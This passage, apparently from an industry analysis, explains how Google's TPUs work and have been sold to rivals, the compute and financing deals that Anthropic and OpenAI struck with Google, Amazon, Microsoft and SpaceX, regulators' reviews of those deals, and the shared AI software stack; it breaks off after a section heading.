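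The talks could help Anthropic even if Samsung never makes the chip. Google and Amazon have more reason to offer good terms to a customer that might leave, and Samsung can offer scarce memory chips in return for a large order. Smaller developers have little of this leverage, because designing an advanced chip can cost hundreds of millions of dollars before there is a working version.

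## Google's TPU, an in-house chip now sold to rivals

Google designed its own AI chip, the TPU, years before its main competitors, and at first nobody outside the company could use it. Of all AI developers, Google was the most likely to have a private hardware advantage that could have grown into a decisive lead. By late 2026, it was selling the TPU to companies whose models compete with its own.

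### How a TPU differs from a GPU

In 2013 Google's engineers worked out that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company might have to double its data centers. They designed a chip to multiply matrices (large tables of numbers), the operation that takes up most of a neural network's time.

Multiplying two tables of 256 by 256 numbers takes about 17 million multiplications but involves only about 131,000 numbers, because the calculation uses each one 256 times. Fetching a number from memory takes much more time and energy than multiplying it, so a good chip fetches it as few times as possible. The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 small multipliers, each holding one number from the first table. Each number from the second table enters at the edge and moves across the grid one step at a time, so the chip can use it in 256 multiplications after fetching it once. At each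 step, a multiplier multiplies the arriving number by the one it holds, adds the result to a running total, and passes the arriving number and the total to its neighbors.

A GPU has thousands of small processors that can each do many kinds of work, and it uses more of its circuitry to manage them. That makes it better than a TPU at unusual calculations. A TPU also wastes capacity on small calculations, since a table of 100 by 100 numbers fills only 15% of its grid. The two designs have become more alike since 2017, when Nvidia began building matrix units into its GPUs.

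The other difference is how the chips connect. A large model must be spread across many chips, which exchange results constantly during training. Google wires each of its big training TPUs directly to six neighbors, in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite faces also connect. Its 2025 chip, Ironwood, can form a single group of 9,216 this way. Nvidia's racks from the same year joined 72 GPUs at full speed and relied on a slower network between racks. Google's arrangement needs fewer switches, but a message may have to pass through many chips. In a 16 by 16 by 16 cube, the chips farthest from each other are 24 steps apart.

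### The years when Google kept it

Google put the first TPU into its data centers in 2015 and announced it in 2016. Its engineers later reported that the chip ran Google's neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPUs and ordinary processors of the time. Google never rented that version to outsiders, but it gave them access to most later generations after a delay.

| Generation | Google's use or announcement | Open to cloud customers |
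|---|---|---|
| First | In use in 2015 | Never |
| Second | Announced in May 2017 | February 2018 |
| Fourth | In use in 2020 | May 2022 (preview) |
| Sixth (Trillium) | Announced in May 2024 | October 2024 (preview) |
| Seventh (Ironwood) | Announced in April 2025 | November 2025 |

The delay was longest for the fourth generation. Google trained PaLM, then one of the largest language models, on 6,144 of those chips and described it in April 2022, a month before the chips' public preview. Delays since then have been shorter partly because they are counted from the announcement. Google trained Gemini 2.0 on Trillium and released it in December 2024, so its researchers probably had the chip in quantity well before Trillium's preview.

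The TPU let Google add computing power without waiting for Nvidia's chips or paying Nvidia's profit margin. When other companies were waiting most of a year for Nvidia's H100s in 2023, Google could build its own chips.

Google's TPUs didn't give it a decisive lead. OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT on Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's cloud, and in 2023 Google was trying to catch up. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, told Fortune (2026) that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects, which was one reason it merged its two AI research groups that year. Google's researchers had also published the design of the transformer in 2017, after training it on eight Nvidia GPUs, so anyone with ordinary hardware could use the most valuable idea of the period.

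This is only one case, and Google may have fallen behind because it was cautious about releasing products or because its researchers were split between two groups. But Google had plenty of money and several years of exclusive use of a very good chip, and it still didn't stay ahead.

### From renting to selling

Google began renting out TPUs in February 2018, at $6.50 an hour for a board of four chips. For years the business was small compared with Nvidia's, but Anthropic made it large.

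In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* values the deal at "tens of billions of dollars" and expects it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. The companies didn't publish a price per chip. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of the chips from Broadcom for about $10 billion and rent the other 600,000 from Google for about $42 billion. That comes to about $25,000 per purchased chip and $70,000 per rented chip over the life of the contract, though the rent also covers the building, the power and Google's profit.

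In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs, starting in 2027. Broadcom said its part was about 3.5 gigawatts.

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing that autumn gave much larger sums. Parekh lists the amounts connected with TPUs, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives a higher figure for Google Cloud from an amended filing.

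| Arrangement | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Leases through Broadcom | $161.2 billion over five years | TPU systems |
| Contracts with Google Cloud | At least $121.3 billion | Computing, with no breakdown between TPUs and other chips |
| Possible further spending, 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion | TPU computing from Google and other providers |

The total is between $407 billion and $433 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on all its computing in the first half of 2026. The Broadcom leases alone average $32 billion a year, nearly twice that rate. The fraction of Anthropic's future computing that will run on TPUs is harder to estimate because the sources disagree on the total. Downing puts the company's chip contracts at about $800 billion, while *Anthropic plans to spend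 up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a much lower figure.

Broadcom also lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of its lease fees in notes instead of cash, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of its fees this way and made no payments on the note for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion. Like Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI, the arrangement lets a developer use more chips than it could pay for at the time. The public version of the contracts omits the price of a TPU system.

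Other buyers came later. In July 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that it had delivered TPUs to customers' own data centers for the first time that spring (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). It didn't name the customers, and the revenue was small. By October Meta was using TPUs to run AI models for its users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Oracle plans to rent out the eighth generation from 2027, which will make it the first major cloud company other than Google to do so. Parekh adds that Oracle is buying the chips for large customers it shares with Google.

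OpenAI would be the most surprising customer. It rented some TPUs from Google in 2025, then said it had no plans to use them at scale. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* reported a planned purchase, citing one unnamed person. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) gives a similar account but adds that the terms were not final. Neither company would comment. But OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead work on making its frontier models run well on TPUs, for both training and use, which suggests that it is serious about adopting them.

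### Google's shares in Anthropic

Google reportedly paid about $300 million for roughly 10% of Anthropic in late 2022. Court filings made public in March 2025 showed that Google had invested more than $3 billion, owned 14% and could own no more than 15%. It had no voting rights and no board seat.

In April 2026, the month of the multi-gigawatt agreement, Google reportedly committed another $10 billion to Anthropic at a $350 billion valuation, with up to $30 billion to follow. The contracts that Rijo describes allow Google to make that $30 billion depend on Anthropic's revenue, though the targets are secret. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use*, Google could also buy $10 billion of shares at Anthropic's public offering price, which would reduce the amount available under a separate financing agreement. The filing listed no such purchase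 as of November 10.

Those shares would carry no votes either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of non-voting stock, held mainly by the company's business partners. So Google can't direct Anthropic as a shareholder, but it may still have considerable influence as a supplier and a source of conditional funding.

### Why Google sells to a competitor

Google is the kind of supplier Hart and Tirole warned about, because it owns one developer outright and sells chips to others. In the earlier example, two developers earn a combined 80 before paying for chips, and the supplier takes 56 of that, leaving 12 for each developer. A supplier that owned all of one developer and 14% of the other would make about 70 by serving both (56 + 12 + 0.14 × 12). If it could drive the second developer out of business, it would make 100.

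Google can't do that, because Anthropic can buy Nvidia's GPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips instead. If Google refused to sell and Anthropic bought equally good chips elsewhere, the two developers would still compete. Google would keep about 42 in total, 40 from its own developer and the rest from its small share of Anthropic's profit. Refusing would cost it 28, and the money would go to Nvidia or Amazon. Hart and Tirole predicted that an integrated company in this position keeps selling.

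Google's stake in Anthropic makes the choice to supply a rival easier. When a customer leaves Gemini, Google's family of AI models, for Anthropic's Claude, Google loses a sale but recovers part of the profit through its stake and the rent Anthropic pays for chips. At the $350 billion valuation reported for Google's April investment, each percentage point of Anthropic that Google owned was worth $3.5 billion.

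Selling TPUs also lets Google spread the cost of each TPU design over more chips. Larger orders should help Google and Broadcom get memory and packaging, which matters when TSMC's capacity limits how many TPUs they can build. The sales also help pay for Google's expansion. Parekh reports that Alphabet expects capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and that its free cash flow had turned negative by the third quarter.

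Google still buys GPUs from Nvidia, partly because its cloud customers ask for them. Each customer that adapts its software to TPUs weakens Nvidia's position as a supplier, including to Google.

Google could make these deals without wanting Anthropic to succeed. Even if it expected Gemini to win, it might still sell chips to rivals as long as it believed they would otherwise find them elsewhere.

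### Who gets TPUs in a shortage

That reasoning is weaker when chips are scarce. A rival that Google turned away might not find enough chips elsewhere. Google could also use the chips itself or rent them to another customer, so refusing would cost it much less than 28.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told investors in July 2026 that Google first sets aside the TPUs it needs to keep up at the frontier of AI (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). Even in the cloud business, he said, Google uses its TPUs and GPUs mainly to serve its own models. It encourages customers who want the chips themselves to install them in their own buildings or in other companies' data centers, including through one project with the investment firm Blackstone. This saves Google space and power, but Google still has to supply the chips.

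In October Pichai said that DeepMind's research and frontier models get priority for Google's computing, and that this means "forgoing short-term revenues". EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* reports that he gave no figures for the lost revenue or for DeepMind's share. He also said the supply available in 2026 reflected decisions he made in 2024, and that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027.

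Giving DeepMind priority for TPUs can push most of a shortage onto outside customers. Suppose Google expects to make four million TPUs in a year and needs 1.8 million for itself, leaving 2.2 million for outsiders. If it can make only three million, roughly the cut that trade publications reported for 2026, and still takes 1.8 million, outsiders get 1.2 million. A 25% drop in output therefore reduces their supply by 45%.

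Pichai said Google's cloud business plans around its existing commitments, so Anthropic should be better protected than a newcomer. But its contracts may not protect it completely. Sean points out that Anthropic must pay for the capacity it has reserved from Google, but only as that capacity arrives. Late delivery would therefore delay Google's revenue, and it isn't clear what other penalty Google would face.

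If Google honors its contracts in full, DeepMind could have to wait for chips. Losing a tenth of its chips would stretch a 90-day training run to 100 days, or force it to train a smaller model. Google hasn't reported any such delay to Gemini. It has rented computing, including GPUs from SpaceX, for short periods to help some customers, so it was clearly short of capacity. Pichai has said he spends an hour a week on detailed decisions about who gets TPUs. He told Kantrowitz, the host of the October interview, that companies across the industry would have preferred to plan for twice as much capacity.

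DeepMind would keep another advantage even if chips were divided fairly, because it helps Google design each TPU and can plan its models around a chip that outsiders have not seen. Customers have begun to influence the designs as well. In November 2026, Google announced two new versions, one with stronger encryption and one with more memory, after outside organizations asked for those features. But both use chips that Google had already designed (Rijo, 2026, *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers*). A new chip takes years to develop, so customers' current requests will probably not affect the chips themselves until late in the decade.

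### Is it all Anthropic?

Huang told Patel in April 2026 that Anthropic accounted for all the growth in TPUs, and described the company as an exception, not the start of a trend. He had an obvious reason to play down a competing chip. His claim about growth can't apply to the TPUs that Google uses itself, but he may have meant only those that outsiders use.

On that reading, he was close to right about the money at the time. Anthropic's contracts were far larger than any others that Google or its customers had announced, although reports of a multibillion-dollar rental by Meta had appeared in February. Google had only just started delivering TPUs to customers' own data centers, if it had started at all.

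The claim has turned out to be a poor forecast. Google now has nearly 100 TPU customers, Rijo reports, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet said TPU system sales contributed meaningfully to growth in its cloud revenue, which had doubled in a year to $30.7 billion. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said in September that its TPU business was twice the size of the nearest cloud competitor's chip business, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026).

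A count of customers is weak evidence, though, because a university may rent a few dozen chips and Anthropic a million. Google doesn't publish TPU revenue by customer, and the sizes of the Meta and Oracle deals are unknown. Anthropic's contracts with Google Cloud equal almost a quarter of Google Cloud's mid-2026 order backlog of $514 billion, not counting what Anthropic leases through Broadcom. Anthropic could easily still account for most of the TPUs used outside Google.

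Deliveries in 2027 will be a better test, because Oracle's service begins that year and Alphabet expects to record more revenue then from selling TPUs outright. A large order from OpenAI would settle the question. It would also mean that Google supplied both of its main American rivals while keeping priority access to the chips.

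## Cloud companies that host and fund labs they compete with

Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, like Google, compete with their own customers. They rent computing to leading AI developers while building models of their own. Microsoft tried to be OpenAI's only cloud provider, Amazon developed a chip with Anthropic's help, and SpaceX rented out data centers that its own AI developer, xAI, had been using.

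### Microsoft as OpenAI's only cloud

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and an exclusive partnership followed, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI agreed to run its work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft could expect to get much of its money back in computing fees. In 2020 Microsoft unveiled a supercomputer built for OpenAI alone, with about 10,000 GPUs and 285,000 CPU cores. Later that year it acquired an exclusive license to GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. By 2024 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI.

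The exclusivity restricted OpenAI more than Microsoft. OpenAI couldn't move its training to another cloud, but Microsoft could rent computing power to OpenAI's rivals and train its own models. In that respect the deal resembled the contracts Aghion and Bolton studied, which bind a buyer to keep competing sellers out. The deal still helped OpenAI during the GPU shortage, when Microsoft got far more H100s than Google or Amazon, largely for OpenAI's use.

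Exclusivity became a problem for OpenAI when it wanted more computing than Microsoft would build. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that he hadn't wanted the company to become a host for a single customer. Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* that OpenAI's outstanding orders came to 2.5 times Azure's annual revenue. They also describe a year-long pause in Microsoft's data center plans, which lowered their forecast of the company's 2027 capacity.

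Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, and OpenAI will pay $12 billion to use it unless OpenAI runs out of money, in which case the owner gets nothing. A cloud company that thinks OpenAI has an 80% chance of paying expects $9.6 billion, so it doesn't build. A company that puts the chance at 90% expects $10.8 billion, so it would build. An exclusive contract therefore limits OpenAI to the computing that one company is confident enough to build, while without such a contract OpenAI can go to whichever company is most optimistic.

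OpenAI got out of the arrangement in stages.

| Date | New terms | What Microsoft kept |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI may use Oracle's data centers as an extension of Azure | OpenAI still buys its computing through Microsoft |
| January 2025 | OpenAI may get new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declines to supply it | The first chance to supply new capacity |
| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up that first chance | Azure remains the only cloud for OpenAI's API, the service other companies use to build on its models |
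| April 2026 | OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud | New products normally reach Azure first |

The change in January 2025 came with Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. The change had little effect at first. Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Amazon's AI Resurgence* that as of June 2025, all of OpenAI's cloud spending, more than $10 billion, still went to Azure. New data centers take a long time to build, so a developer that is free to leave its supplier may still depend on it for a year or more. OpenAI's contracts with other suppliers then grew quickly, to about $22 billion with CoreWeave, a reported $300 billion with Oracle and $38 billion with Amazon.

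In October 2025 OpenAI in effect gained more freedom by promising to spend another $250 billion on Azure, a figure from Lockwood's summary of the terms. The agreement left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI, not far below the one-third stake that made exclusivity profitable for the supplier in the earlier example, but Microsoft had also lost interest in building everything OpenAI wanted.

The remaining restriction on the API soon conflicted with another deal. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and to distribute a new OpenAI product for businesses, index.vn reports. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April memo that the partnership with Microsoft limited OpenAI's reach among large companies. Later that month Microsoft (2026) announced the terms now in force, which removed the conflict with the Amazon deal, according to another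 article on index.vn. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and keeps a license to its models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI.

The new agreement also dropped what The Decoder calls the "controversial AGI clause". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Microsoft's original license excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have withheld its technology from its main supplier just when that technology became most valuable. Microsoft now keeps its license through 2032 regardless of how capable OpenAI's models become. If OpenAI builds a breakthrough into a model before then, Microsoft will also have rights to that model, which makes it somewhat less likely that OpenAI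 alone will gain a decisive lead.

Microsoft also supports Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals. It offers Anthropic's Claude models to Azure customers, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company, alongside a larger investment from Nvidia. Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft through May 2033, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing.

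### Amazon and a chip that Anthropic helped design

Amazon wanted a customer that could do for its cloud, AWS, what OpenAI had done for Azure. It invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, with an option to raise that to $4 billion, and another $4 billion in November 2024. Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips and named AWS its primary partner for training models.

Amazon's newer financing depends on how much computing Anthropic takes. Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in April 2026. Zinner reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036. If Amazon provides the full amount, its investments since 2023 will total about $28 billion, or a quarter of that minimum. Even if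 Anthropic spent all of it on Amazon's cloud, it would need the other three quarters from customers or other investors.

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it generally has to pay the difference, and it can end the agreement early only if Amazon seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the problem. These terms protect Amazon from the risk that made Microsoft cautious about OpenAI, as long as Anthropic can pay.

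Amazon also earns money when Anthropic's models sell. AWS customers can use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, and Amazon bills them. Ontiveros and colleagues believe Amazon gets a fee for the computing plus a share of the revenue, which makes the business more profitable than renting out chips. They estimate that at least 80% of Bedrock's customers use Anthropic's models. Amazon has its own models, called Nova, but if Claude's sales fell, Amazon would probably lose more than it would gain through Nova.

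Amazon holds $6.2 billion in interest-free loans to Anthropic. The loans were supposed to convert into shares, but that would have taken Amazon above a 12% ownership limit. When they come due, Amazon can subtract them from money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

Anthropic's influence on Trainium may matter more than the money. Ontiveros and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic was heavily involved in designing the chip. They also compared Trainium2 with Nvidia's GB200.

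| | Trainium2 | Nvidia GB200 | Trainium2 as a share of GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 667 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 27% |
| Bytes read from memory per second | 2.9 trillion | 8 trillion | 36% |

Trainium2 is slower than the Nvidia chip at both arithmetic and reading memory, but the gap is smaller for memory. That suits it to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. The model generates its attempts one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and the chip has to read the whole model from memory for each token. If the model takes up 50 billion bytes and does two calculations per byte, Trainium2 needs about 17 milliseconds to read it and 0.15 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. Trainium2 is the better buy for this work if it costs less than 36% as much as the Nvidia chip, compared with 27% for work limited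 by arithmetic. In practice, a chip generates many answers at once and reads the model once for all of them, so Trainium2's advantage depends on how many answers it can handle together.

A chip shaped around Anthropic's methods could have given it a private advantage, like the one Google had with its early TPUs. Ontiveros and colleagues expected Anthropic and Google DeepMind to be the only AI labs that would soon have such close control over their hardware. But Amazon owns Trainium and can rent it to anyone. In February 2026, OpenAI expanded its $38 billion AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years and agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Some of what Amazon learned from Anthropic should therefore help OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival. Anthropic keeps a head start because its engineers have spent years adapting software to Trainium.

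Amazon may invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, more than the $28 billion it has invested in or offered to Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft now each back both developers. For a while, Amazon's partnership with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI looked like the competing pairs in Hart and Tirole's model of a shortage. But neither cloud company could supply everything its partner wanted, and each had a good reason to sell to the other's partner.

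### Why SpaceX rents to its rivals

SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it merged with Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models. Three months later it began renting GPUs in Memphis, Tennessee, to Anthropic.

Under the terms in SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a lower initial rate in May and June, for capacity at two data centers, Colossus and Colossus II. The payments would total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). But either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice, so at any time SpaceX could count on only about three more months of payments, or $3.75 billion.

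Google signed a similar deal in June, agreeing to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment, according to a regulatory filing reported by The Next Web. That is about $8,400 per GPU per month. Four months' rent would pay for a $30,000 chip, though not for the building, power and networking. Google described the deal as bridge capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google can end the deal on 90 days' notice from 2027.

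Technical problems partly explain SpaceX's seemingly odd decision to rent computing to Anthropic, a competitor that is ahead of it. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble using the original Colossus for Grok. Signals were slow to travel between Colossus and two other sites more than 10 miles away, Colossus's network was aging, and it contained several generations of Nvidia chips.

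Mixed chips are a problem because the chips in a large training run usually have to wait for one another. Suppose a site has 1,000 old chips and 1,000 new ones that are twice as fast. If each chip gets the same amount of work, the new ones sit idle half the time, and the site does the work of 2,000 old chips instead of 3,000. A developer that mainly wants to answer customers' requests can avoid this by running groups of chips independently. Anthropic badly needed capacity for answering requests. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, notes that Anthropic had been making subscribers use up their limits faster at busy times.

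These problems don't mean SpaceX had chips to spare. SpaceX told investors that it had enough for its own models and its customers. But Cape Fear Advisors points out in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that SpaceX also listed its need for many more AI chips among its risks. Google could cancel, or take fewer chips at a lower price, if SpaceX missed a September delivery date, which suggests that SpaceX had not yet installed all the hardware it was renting out.

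SpaceX also needed money. Alderson thinks its approaching stock market listing was one motive, along with the general shortage of computing and SpaceX's skill at building data centers quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from its AI business rose to $7.56 billion from $2.56 billion the quarter before, and SpaceX made its first operating profit as a public company (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). It spent $19.6 billion on capital projects that quarter. Anthropic now expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all its capacity arrives in December. Together with Google's rent, that would be about $12 billion a quarter, more than half of what SpaceX spent on capital projects in the third quarter.

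SpaceX had relatively little AI business to lose. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, summarizes a *New York Times* account of how SpaceX makes its money from the competitors it wants to beat. Suppose the rented chips let Anthropic take customers worth $10 billion in yearly profit from other developers, in proportion to their market shares. If Grok has 5% of that market, SpaceX loses $500 million, far less than the $15 billion a year in the original contract. If Grok had 40%, SpaceX would lose $4 billion and might prefer to keep the chips. A leading developer therefore has more reason to keep its chips than one that has fallen behind. Rentals like these should help leading developers keep up with each other, but they may also widen the gap between the leaders and the developer renting out its chips.

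### Ninety days' notice

SpaceX could become less willing to supply Anthropic with compute if Grok improved. Musk said in June that the deal's short term had been SpaceX's idea, because "we might need the compute back at some point" (Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). In July he promised not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). The contracts still allow SpaceX to stop supplying Anthropic without giving a reason.

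| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | How Anthropic's contract can end early |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion through April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion through May 2033 | As with Amazon, but Anthropic can also cancel capacity that never arrived |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | Either company can give 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

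Headline totals often hide this difference. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has pledged "at least $389.9 billion" to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. That sum includes the maximum of $120.5 billion for SpaceX. Without it, the total is about $269 billion.

At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) estimates in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic will pay about $46 billion under its longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027. SpaceX, a direct competitor, could therefore soon account for about 45% of Anthropic's spending on computing, and could withdraw its capacity in three months. The first agreement could end by early April 2027, before much of the replacement capacity arrives. The share of Anthropic's computing capacity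 at risk is probably smaller than 45%, because short-term capacity costs more.

If SpaceX evicted Anthropic, it would lose $9.3 billion in quarterly rent. That is a strong reason to keep Anthropic while other customers are hard to find, but SpaceX would lose much less if another customer were waiting. Musk said in November that Google wanted more of SpaceX's computing, Kowalski reports. If so, payments from Google, another of Anthropic's rivals, might replace some of the lost rent. In a glut of computing, Anthropic would have the advantage and could bargain for a lower price by using its own right to leave.

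Anthropic is trying to rely less on companies it competes with. It has built software that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD, so it can move at least some of its work when a supplier fails it. Forlini also describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which partners find land and power and run data centers for it. Anthropic expects the plan to account for a growing share of its computing spending, but building a data center takes much longer than 90 days.

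### What regulators looked for

The US Federal Trade Commission's staff study of January 2025 examined what cloud companies had received from OpenAI and Anthropic besides shares. Some partnerships gave the cloud company a right to be consulted about important decisions, or a say in some of them. Microsoft had a nonvoting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024 during antitrust scrutiny. The staff also found terms that limited developers' freedom to work with other cloud companies, and terms that required developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it hard for a developer to switch suppliers.

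The staff were also concerned that the cloud companies could obtain sensitive technical and financial information that a developer didn't share with others, and might use it to build their own models.

Even a host with no special rights knows how many chips a customer has, how fast they are and when they are busy. Suppose 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second, run at full power for 90 days. The host can guess that the developer achieves 30% to 50% of that speed, in which case the training run would have used between 2.3 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26 operations. The host therefore has a fair idea of the model's scale months before any other competitor, though it can't tell how good the model will be. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "gain insight" into its business and needs, and might "prioritize their own compute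 needs".

The study doesn't seem to have led to a case against any of the partnerships. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who dissented from part of it, became the agency's chairman three days after it came out. In its case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stake in Anthropic, but it dropped the proposal in March 2025 after Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt its ability to compete.

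British and European authorities mostly asked whether these investments counted as mergers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that it couldn't review Amazon's investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic's British revenue and the companies' combined market share were too small. It also declined to investigate Google's stake because it found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it ended its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It thought Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, and noted that OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for computing. It added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

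The European Commission also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, though it asked further questions about exclusivity. German officials had reached a similar result in 2023, but on the grounds that OpenAI had too little business in Germany when Microsoft first invested.

Merger rules don't address this problem well, because a cloud company can hurt a developer without controlling it. Amazon could own 12% of Anthropic, have no votes, and still delay Anthropic's next model by delivering chips three months late. SpaceX could do more damage with no stake. Rules about how cloud companies treat their customers would address such harm more directly. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to designate AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, which would subject them to such rules whether or not they control any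 AI developer.

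## CUDA, PyTorch and JAX, the software developers share

A developer that loses one supplier's chips can move its work to another's only if its software runs on both. AI developers build most of their software on the same few programs, nearly all free, so an improvement to one can reach every rival at once. But companies still control some of these programs, and the largest labs have replaced parts of them with their own code.

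### From one line of code to the chip

Attention is the operation a transformer uses to relate each token of a text to the others. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score for how much the second token matters to the first. The output for each token is an average of the values, with high-scoring tokens counting for more:

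O = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d is the length of each query. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights in each row add up to 1. A text of N tokens has N² scores, so doubling the length quadruples the work.

A researcher can ask for all of this in one line of PyTorch. On an Nvidia GPU, the request passes through up to five steps:

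1. PyTorch looks for a ready-made kernel, a small program that carries out one operation efficiently on a particular chip. If it finds one, it goes straight to step 5.
2. If the researcher has altered the formula, for example to give distant tokens less weight, PyTorch's compiler breaks the code into basic operations and adds the extra ones that training needs.
3. Inductor, the last part of that compiler, writes a new kernel in Triton or in CuTeDSL, a Python-based language from Nvidia.
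4. Another compiler translates the kernel into low-level instructions for the GPU.
5. CUDA loads the instructions onto the GPU and starts the calculation.

PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* shows the code for one altered formula at several of these stages. Developers that use JAX usually go through XLA, an open-source compiler from Google that produces code for both TPUs and GPUs.

| Software | Purpose | Who runs it | Terms |
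|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Framework for writing models | Began at Meta, under the Linux Foundation since 2022 | Open source |
| JAX | Framework for writing models | Google | Open source |
| Triton | Language and compiler for kernels | OpenAI, with many outside contributors | Open source |
| CUDA | Platform for programming Nvidia's chips | Nvidia | Free but proprietary |
| cuDNN | Ready-made kernels for Nvidia's chips | Nvidia | Free but closed-source |

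Of the three, PyTorch comes closest to common property. The first board of its foundation included AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and its September 2026 release had 487 contributors (PyTorch, 2026). But any program that runs on an Nvidia chip still depends on software that only Nvidia controls.

### How FlashAttention spread

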